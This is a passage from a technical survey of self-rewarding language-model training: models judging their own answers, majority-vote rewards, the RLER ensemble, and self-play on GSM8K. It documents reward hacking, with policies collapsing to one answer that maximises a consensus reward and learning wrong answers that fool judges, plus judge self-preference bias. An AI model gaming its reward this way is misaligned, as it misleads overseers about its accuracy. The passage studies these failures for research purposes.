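On RewardBench, labels that the two judges agreed on were more accurate than either judge's labels alone. If one judge is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on would be right 78% of the time. But training the judges to agree makes their errors less independent. In Zhou and colleagues' runs with Mistral 7B Instruct, the accuracy of the agreed labels kept rising over three rounds, so the loss of independence had not yet outweighed the benefit. Like CREAM's comparison of successive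 models, the method cannot detect an error that both judges make.

### Judges that go out of date

Meta-Rewarding assumes that a judge becomes less useful as the policy changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition mathematics problems. The solutions came from nine models, split into an older group that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a newer group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. The researchers trained three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, each with three training methods.

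All nine judges trained on the older models' solutions were less accurate on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer solutions improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained this way lost little accuracy on the older solutions, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those solutions. Training first on one group and then on the other gave more balanced results.

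These losses are moderate, but they may understate the problem in a training loop, because the newer models had not trained against these judges, whereas a policy moves towards whatever its own judge overrates. Singh and colleagues also updated their judges with known correct answers. Meta-Rewarding updates its judge with the model's own verdicts, so the judge is trained on current responses but gets no new information about which are correct.

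### A checker with the judge's own parameters

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge using only verdicts from the judge's own model as the reward. The judge decides whether a response meets each of several written criteria and explains why. A copy of the same model, updated after every training step, then grades the explanation. Judging and grading are therefore separate tasks with different output formats, but the grader has the same parameters as the judge.

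The checker's answer format had a large effect on accuracy. In the first design, both judge and checker answered yes or no. Between training steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy only rose from 72.9% to 73.0%. Training had only made "yes" more likely in both roles. When the checker gave a grade from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%.

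Improvement did not last indefinitely. The table shows accuracy for a judge built on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5.

| Test | Before training | Selected version | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria (%) | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria (%) | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
| Medical answers, HealthBench (%) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |

Liu and colleagues selected the version from around step 130 using 100 prompts with human-verified labels, which were not used in the reward. After that step, accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising, but the checker's grades diverged from the human-verified ones and the judge did worse on broader tests. They therefore still needed human labels to decide when to stop.

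The paper concludes that the judge and checker must improve together, but its comparisons are less decisive. A frozen copy of the original model was a poor checker, scoring at most 62.7% on the hard criteria. A separate 27-billion-parameter checker reached 73.1%, almost the same as the shared model. The separate checker did much worse than the shared model on HealthBench, at 79.8%, but slightly better on two other held-out tests.

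*RecurSE* gives the best evidence here that another layer of self-judgement can help. The judge improved on tests with human labels, although its reward used none. Training on preference pairs labelled by the improved judge raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 80.9% to 81.5%, while labels from the original judge lowered it to 79.0%. The extra layer probably helps the model apply knowledge it already has but uses unreliably. It cannot supply facts the model lacks, and it strengthens any bias that the judge and checker share, such as one towards "yes" answers or high scores.

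### Self-judging in commercial models

Large developers now train the judge and the policy as one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a policy that serves as its own reward model on tasks without a simple check. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to respond, using only a small, varied set of human annotations. According to the report, this makes the scoring robust.

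Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, brought in more outside information. Kimi K2 learned to judge from preference data, then ranked its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating this judge on the model's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers. Unlike a meta-judge's verdicts, the results of these checks can contradict the model. Using current responses also addresses the ageing that Singh and colleagues measured. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends model-based judging to coding and search agents, on top of verified rewards, and uses several alternative sets of criteria to make any one set harder for the policy to exploit.

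Some evidence suggests that self-judgement can improve alongside an external check. In *StraTA* (2026), a method for training agents, the model identifies its own faulty steps. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, as assessed by GPT-5.5. The self-judged reward had only a small weight compared with the reward for the actual outcome.

Training a judge on checkable tasks may not correct its preferences about style. Kimi K2's criteria penalised disclaimers and hedging and favoured clear, decisive answers. Moonshot acknowledged that this could reward overconfidence on questions that call for caution. Practice on mathematics problems might teach the judge to spot a wrong calculation without changing its preference for decisive answers.

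## Self-rewarding reinforcement learning: confident mistakes and an ensemble remedy

On problems with a short final answer, a model can reward itself without writing a verdict by solving each problem several times and rewarding the answers that agree. Developers usually combine this reward with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so the policy learns from every answer in a group rather than from one chosen and one rejected response. The policy also updates after each batch of problems, so a round is a single training step instead of thousands of prompts, and a wrong reward can influence the next batch.

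### Rewards from agreement

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem eight times. Five attempts give the same wrong answer, two are right, and one gives a different wrong answer. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The frequency reward gives each attempt the fraction of the eight attempts that share its answer, here 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

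GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual training algorithm, turns these rewards into advantages by comparing them within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the whole attempt, including its reasoning, more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

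| Attempts | True labels | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the same wrong answer | −0.58 | +0.77 | +0.76 |
| Two with the right answer | +1.73 | −1.29 | −1.07 |
| One with another wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.29 | −1.68 |

Both self-made rewards push the policy towards the common mistake about equally hard. The frequency reward is slightly more favourable to the right answer, and it can even reinforce a close runner-up, because every answer whose share exceeds the average reward gets a positive advantage. If 45% of attempts gave one wrong answer, 40% were right and the rest all differed, the frequency reward would reinforce both leading answers.

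*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) both prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority-vote training drives the probability of the leading answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong.

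### How often a consensus is right

The reward therefore depends on calibration, where the model's confidence is the share of its attempts that agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, which 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected in batches of 50 per question. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

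The most consistent model was the worst calibrated. On GPQA science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the consensus was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, reached that level of agreement in 59% of cases, and its consensus was wrong in 28% of them. Agreement can be a better guide to accuracy on easier problems. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between agreement and accuracy for four models on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark.

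Sampling more answers does not correct a policy that prefers a wrong one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from the chance error of a small sample, which shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote among nine attempts is right about 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2% of the time.

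A weak consensus causes a different problem. If the most common answer appears in only two of 16 attempts, GRPO gives each of those two attempts an advantage of 2.65, because so few share the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding no answer unless one is clearly ahead. This protects against scattered guesses but not against confident mistakes.

### Early gains, then collapse

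In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on three problem sets, using the majority vote among 32 attempts at each problem in place of a true label. They tested the model on separate competition problems. When trained on two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with true labels. When it was trained on the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

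As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. Its responses became almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. Giving the same answer every time is an optimal strategy for this reward because the attempts then always agree. Training on the easier MATH problems ended the same way after more than two passes through the data.

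In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model settle on the answer "1". Its average reward, which included a point for formatting, rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% but ended at 75.1%. When Ye and colleagues trained the larger model's reasoning but blocked direct updates to the final-answer text, its accuracy ended at 80.3%.

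Tuning mostly delays the decline rather than preventing it. He et al. tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence and found that accuracy rose and then fell under nearly all settings. Even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They found that true labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop training. Taking all the votes from the starting model, instead of from the changing policy, kept training stable with similar accuracy. Training on the one-third of problems with the strongest consensus also delayed the collapse and required no true labels.

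The model did not lose accuracy when it trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that it soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a given problem, so all attempts earned the same reward and learning stopped. With a large training set, the model's answers still vary on some problems, so training keeps pushing it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

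### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority votes often reward mistakes, yet models still improve early in training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute these early gains to the way a training step combines many problems. They calculated the parameter changes that majority votes and true labels would produce from the same attempts. On five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected changes pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

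At ordinary batch sizes, the model's attempts at a problem account for less than 1% of the change in its output on that problem. Wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the useful updates share a direction and add up. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

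The effect of reward errors on the update depends on whether they follow a common pattern. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the update kept its direction. Reversing the same share by a rule based on length cut the cosine similarity with the true update from about 1 to 0.29, and when the rule reversed 31%, the update pointed away from the true one.

This may also explain the later collapse. Early mistakes differ from problem to problem, but a policy that answers "1" everywhere makes the same mistake on all of them. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison covered only 20 training steps, too few to test this. Even in those steps, training on true labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts per problem on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. They also found that votes from a frozen starting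 model gave labels nearly as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the true update.

### Three measures of a biased reward

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the instability to rewards that follow the policy's confidence. They define three measures, which the eight attempts above can illustrate.

Reward noise is the average distance between the reward $r_i$ and the true reward $r_i^*$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a group of $G$ attempts,

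$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

The majority-vote reward is off by 1 on the five common mistakes and the two right answers, so its noise is 7/8, or 0.875. For the frequency reward, it is

$$\frac{5(0.625) + 2(0.75) + 0.125}{8} \approx 0.59$$

If the five matching answers had been right and the other three wrong, the majority-vote reward would have had no noise, and the frequency reward would have had noise of 0.31. Majority voting is therefore better than the frequency reward when the consensus is right and worse when it is wrong.

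Policy–reward coupling compares the reward used in training with the reward $\tilde r_i$ that the policy's own attempts would produce:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

When the policy votes on its own answers, $r_i$ and $\tilde r_i$ are identical and coupling is 1. In the example, training on true labels would give a coupling of 0.125 with the majority-vote reward. If the majority had been right, true labels would also have given a coupling of 1. High coupling is harmful only when the policy is wrong, so Tan and colleagues report coupling separately for right and wrong majority answers.

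Skew shows whether the errors favour wrong answers or penalise right ones. Let FN be the average amount by which rewards fall below the true ones, FP the average amount by which they exceed them, and $p$ the share of right answers:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last term is the ratio expected if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative skew means over-reward. In the example, majority voting gives 0.25/0.625 − 0.25/0.75, or about +0.07, even though most of the errors reward wrong answers. Pooling several problems makes the bias clearer. Adding a problem that the policy gets right all eight times creates no new errors but raises $p$ to 0.625, and the skew becomes −1.27.

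### Varying each measure separately

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of each measure by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They generated the problems themselves because models may have seen popular benchmarks during pretraining. They started with true rewards, then reversed some at random to add noise, changed the balance between over- and under-reward, or tied the errors to the policy's current predictions.

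More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same noise level, accuracy was higher when more of the errors were right answers that went unrewarded rather than wrong answers that were rewarded. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

A small calculation shows why over-reward is worse. With true labels, the two right attempts in a group of eight each have an advantage of +1.73. If the reward misses one of them, the other's advantage rises to +2.65, and every wrong attempt still has a negative advantage. If the reward misses both, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. But if it rewards one wrong attempt along with the two right ones, all three have an advantage of +1.29, so training strengthens the wrong attempt as much as each right one.

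Tan and colleagues also ran ordinary majority-vote training and used true labels to correct some of the rewards:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of rewarded wrong answers | 66.6 |
| 30% of rewarded wrong answers | 75.4 |
| 50% of rewarded wrong answers | 83.1 |
| All rewarded wrong answers | 96.0 |
| All missed right answers | 74.8 |

This comparison does not equalise the number of corrections, because when the vote picks a wrong answer, the wrong answers it rewards usually outnumber the right answers it fails to reward. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence that over-reward does more harm per error.

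Without corrections, noise increased during self-rewarded training and the errors shifted towards over-reward. The policy also stopped producing some right answers it had produced before. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 89.2% of the test problems, but after majority-vote training this fell to 60.2%, and voting cannot recover a right answer that none of the attempts contains.

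Using a model as the judge reduced coupling overall, although coupling could stay high on wrong answers. Lower coupling did not make the rewards accurate, and on harder mathematics, training with the judge left the policy worse than before. Separate reward models can fail too. When Ye and colleagues used three reward models that score reasoning steps, the policy's accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps.

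### How RLER works

Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), replaces one policy's vote with a joint vote. Several policies start as copies of the same model, two in the main experiments, and train as follows:

1. Each policy attempts the problem eight times, and RLER pools the attempts. The most common answer becomes the leading answer.
2. RLER weights each policy's votes by how probable the policy found the words in its attempts, then averages across policies. The leading answer's weighted share, $\alpha$, measures the ensemble's confidence.
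3. Each attempt gets a blend of the frequency reward and the majority-vote reward, $(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{freq}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{maj}}$. A confident ensemble relies more on the majority vote, while a divided one gives more credit to minority answers.
4. RLER discards some attempts. It keeps at most $8\alpha$ with the leading answer and at most $8(1-p_j)$ with any other answer, where $p_j$ is that answer's weighted share.
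5. Each policy trains on its own portion of the problems, using attempts from all the policies. This helps to keep the policies different.
6. After training, TIES-Merging, a method for combining model parameters, merges the policies into one model, so using it costs no more than using a single policy.

Suppose the first policy produces the eight attempts from before, and the second gives the common mistake three times, the right answer four times and the other wrong answer once. The pool contains eight common mistakes, six right answers and two other wrong answers. If we leave out the weights for word probability, $\alpha$ is 0.5. A common mistake gets a reward of 0.75, a right answer 0.19 and the other wrong answer 0.06. RLER keeps four of the eight common mistakes, five of the six right answers and both other wrong answers.

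The mistake still gets the highest reward, though fewer copies of it enter training. If the second policy had given six right answers and the common mistake only once, the right answer would have outnumbered the mistake in the pool by eight to six. An ensemble can therefore correct a confident mistake, but only if another policy gives the right answer often enough.

### What the ensemble gained

The table compares RLER with training on true labels and on several self-made rewards. Intuitor rewards confident text, and Co-rewarding also uses votes on reworded problems. The arithmetic results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using RLER with four policies. The competition results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, using RLER with two policies. Accuracy is the average over repeated attempts. The "any right" columns give the share of problems with at least one right answer in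 16 attempts (arithmetic) or eight (competitions).

| Reward | Arithmetic accuracy (%) | Arithmetic, any right (%) | Competition accuracy (%) | Competitions, any right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 | 89.2 | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model as judge | 48.3 | 70.6 | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency | 56.9 | 62.6 | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 57.4 | 60.2 | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Intuitor | 60.4 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 48.3 |
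| Co-rewarding | – | – | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 71.5 | 75.8 | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True labels | 93.2 | 95.5 | 38.9 | 55.5 |

On the competition problems, RLER scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the best self-rewarding baseline (6.2% in relative terms) and 1.4 points lower than training with true labels (3.6%). On arithmetic, its lead over the other self-rewarding methods was larger, but it finished 21.7 points behind training with true labels. The arithmetic gap may better show how much performance is lost without labels, because Qwen models may already have seen some competition problems in pretraining. Outside mathematics, RLER was only 0.3 points ahead of Co-rewarding on MMLU-Pro.

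RLER reduced noise and over-reward during training. Coupling stayed close to 1 when the majority answer was right and fell substantially when it was wrong. Results also varied less between nearby checkpoints than with single-policy majority voting.

Removing parts of the method on the arithmetic problems shows which contributed most:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RLER | 71.5 |
| Without discarding attempts | 69.6 |
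| Ensemble with majority vote only | 67.6 |
| Single policy with blended reward | 63.2 |
| Single policy with majority vote only | 57.4 |

Pooling the policies' votes accounted for 10.2 of the 14.1 points gained over a single policy with a majority vote, and blending and discarding added the other 3.9. Tan and colleagues also got better results by using word probabilities to set the blend, although this may not make the vote more accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and data set, and none significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

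### If the policies grow alike

Like an ensemble of reward models, RLER needs members that make different mistakes. If both policies gave the common mistake in five of eight attempts and the same answers in the other three, each answer's share of the pool would be the same as its share under either policy alone, and coupling would return to 1 under the same reward rule.

Training creates pressure in this direction, because the same pooled vote decides which answers every policy should prefer. Tan and colleagues tracked how much more accurate the joint vote was than the average policy's own vote:

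| Share of training completed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the joint vote (points) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The policies grew more different at first, but more than half of the peak advantage had disappeared by the end. Their answers and wording remained almost as varied as at the peak, so they had not simply become copies of each other. They may have come to share more mistakes, or had fewer separate mistakes left for the others to correct, but the measurements cannot distinguish these explanations.

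Adding policies beyond two brought little benefit. With 16 attempts per problem in total, two policies reached 37.5%, four reached 37.6% and eight reached 37.2%, while memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of policies. With eight policies, each had only two attempts per problem, which made its vote unreliable.

An ensemble should be more varied if its models come from different companies. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan and colleagues trained four such models on their joint vote. The group's majority-vote accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.7% to 50.9%, whereas training each model on its own votes left the group at 48.1%. In their theoretical argument, they assume that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. Ding's exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models casts doubt on that assumption. In the two smaller of three size classes, models from the two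 companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

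## Self-play against a judge on school mathematics: higher pass rates, unchanged accuracy

Majority voting works only for answers that a program can compare. A judge that decides whether a solution is right can score almost anything, but a policy may learn to satisfy the judge without solving more problems. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested for this on GSM8K, where every problem has a known answer. The judge never saw these answers, and Zhou used them to check every final answer but kept the results out of training.

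In the main experiments, Zhou suppressed the reasoning of the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It had to reply at once in a fixed format, with a final answer and a short trace of its working, and it solved only 21% of the problems. The same model solved about 93% when it worked out its own answers as a judge. Zhou suppressed the reasoning deliberately so that the policy would make many mistakes, which training could then make more convincing. The results therefore apply to policies that are usually wrong, and current models are not usually wrong on school mathematics.

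### A judge without an answer key

In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. DPO trained the policy to prefer a passed answer to a failed one on the same problem. Zhou calls this self-play, although the policy has no opponent.

The table shows results on 1,319 test problems. The first two rows are averages over three seeds, and the last comes from one seed.

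| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6 | 93.8 |
| Answers that were right | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Wrong answers the judge passed | 65.1 | 90.6 |

In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not change reliably.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge's reward than the pass rate is. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so even a perfect reward could do little to improve a policy that could not reason. In the same comparison, the pass rate rose by 14 points under the judge's reward but stayed level under the correct-answer reward, so DPO alone did not cause the inflation.

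Because one model both answered and judged, the judge might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge score answers to 128 problems. It passed 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. Those that passed after training were shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

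### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers the judge passes and $N$ the share of right answers it fails. The pass rate is

$$p = a(1-N) + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - aN \le 1-a$$

The gap between pass rate and accuracy is largest when the judge passes every answer. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap cannot exceed 0.80, and Zhou observed 0.74. The next table calculates this limit from accuracy before training, which assumes that accuracy does not fall.

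| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

This limit holds for any judge, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the close fit does not support any particular explanation of the judge's mistakes. The limit does show how much inflation is possible for a given policy. When the 4B model could reason, the judge still passed 54% of its wrong answers after training, but the model gave few wrong answers.

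Inflation also depends on how strict the judge is at the start. Llama 3.1 8B, acting as its own judge, passed only 13% of its wrong answers before training, and its pass rate rose less than Qwen's. Inflation also varies by chance from run to run. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, while accuracy barely changed. In the other two, that share did not rise.

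### Plausibility, correctness and favouritism

Zhou attributes this to the judge rating how plausible an answer looks when it is shown one. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 18, and the policy writes three tidy steps that end in 26. A reader may find each step reasonable and miss the error, but one who had already worked out 18 would notice the mismatch immediately.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is a different fault, because a judge without this tendency can still rate an answer as plausible. An equal bonus for all of the policy's own answers would also cancel out when two of them are compared, although it could raise the share that reach a fixed pass mark.

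Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's own answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified preference using tasks with known answers. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on competition mathematics problems that it had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly.

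That figure does not prove favouritism either, because a judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measuring how much less often the judge chose it. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average probability of 54% to its own wrong answers and about 34% to those of other models, though on only 20 problems. Asking judges to reason before deciding reduced the remaining bias in some models and increased it in others.

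Some judges do seem to favour their own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains commas. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

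The bias extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how judges from four families rated the same candidates. Each judge supported its own family's responses 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Controlling for human verdicts did not shrink this effect, but controlling for how predictable the judge found each text reduced it by 61%. Two responses from one policy can differ in predictability, so this part of the bias would not cancel out in a preference pair.

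Telling a judge who wrote a response can also bias its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent models rate sets of story elements that the models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal who had picked them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that hardly varied their scores. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the judge was told they were its own than when it was told they were another model's. This bias matters for training only if the loop labels each response with its author.

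Favouritism effects of a few points are too small to explain Zhou's result, in which the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%. Favouritism also cannot explain why judges from other model families passed the same mistakes.

### The same mistakes pass other judges

Zhou gave the 4B policy's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge passed, for one seed.

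| Judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must pass | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Gemma passed slightly more of the wrong answers than the model that wrote them did. In the seed shown, the strict ensemble still passed 55%, barely fewer than Llama alone. It would have passed about 47% if the three judges had erred independently. Its average over three seeds was 65%.

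Some of the overlap arose during training. Afterwards, judges from all three families passed 255 wrong answers that they had not all passed before, including 117 that none of them had passed. The policy had trained only against itself, yet it had learned to make mistakes that the other families' judges also missed.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges passes 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the rest. Each judge then passes 50% of the wrong answers. Independent judges would all pass the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 26% of the time:

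$$0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.26$$

If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 51%. Zhou proved that no ordinary voting rule avoids this problem. Making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the share that pass, provided that every judge is more likely to pass a more plausible answer and that an extra vote in favour never turns a pass into a fail. The first condition does not hold for a judge that checks the arithmetic.

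Training against the ensemble did not change accuracy, and the judges passed more wrong answers. When all three judges had to pass an answer for the policy to earn the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. For a Qwen3 14B judge not used in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Using only Llama as the judge for a Qwen policy left a gap of 0.40. RLER's pooled votes improved accuracy, but they came from policies that solved the problems, whereas Zhou's judges only assessed finished solutions.

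### Solving the problem before judging

The judge was told to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain, but it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers when it could see the policy's answer. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer first, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers that passed to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer worked equally well, and the judge still passed 97% of the right answers.

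Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge must therefore be wrong itself, so

$$F \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's estimate of 0.93 for $s$ puts the limit at 0.07. A judge that passes 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions say.

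The method also prevented inflated pass rates when used as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The policy's accuracy in mathematics again stayed roughly flat.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer before using the policy's, but more reasoning may also have helped. In the Gemma experiments, the same Qwen judge passed 62% to 64% of the wrong answers when it assessed them directly, and at most 1% when it solved the problems first. The judge that solved the problems first in these experiments had reasoning enabled and up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its reply, so the comparison changes both the order of work and the amount of reasoning.

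The protection is also weaker when the policy can reason as well as the judge. In the main experiments, the judge could solve most of the problems that the policy failed. If both are the same model with the same freedom to reason, the policy's remaining mistakes will mostly be on problems that the judge fails too. Then $s$ could be close to zero, and the limit would offer no protection. The reward would mainly measure whether the model agrees with itself, as majority voting does.

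### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Having a weak judge solve the problem before judging can make it worse. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, had a judge choose the best one for each problem, and ran hidden tests on the chosen program. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, solving first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the test results from 0.38 to 0.23. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model as its own judge, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

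Much stronger models can fail in the same way. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in 12 batches of eight, basing each new batch on the two highest-scoring programs. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests.

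| Task | Ordinary judging | Solving first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge solve the task first eliminated the problem. On the second task, the judge's solution accepted some badly formed durations. In one of the runs where the judge solved the task first, the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's solution, while their reported scores were close to perfect.

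Gozel suggests testing in advance whether a judge can do the task, which took only 12 requests per judge. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, so luck may partly explain the two clean runs. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and with ordinary judging it gave high scores to only four wrong programs. Neither model solved the duration task. The study covered four small tasks, only two of which showed any inflation, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Even so, the results fit the limit $1-s$, which depends on the judge's skill at the particular task rather than its general ability.

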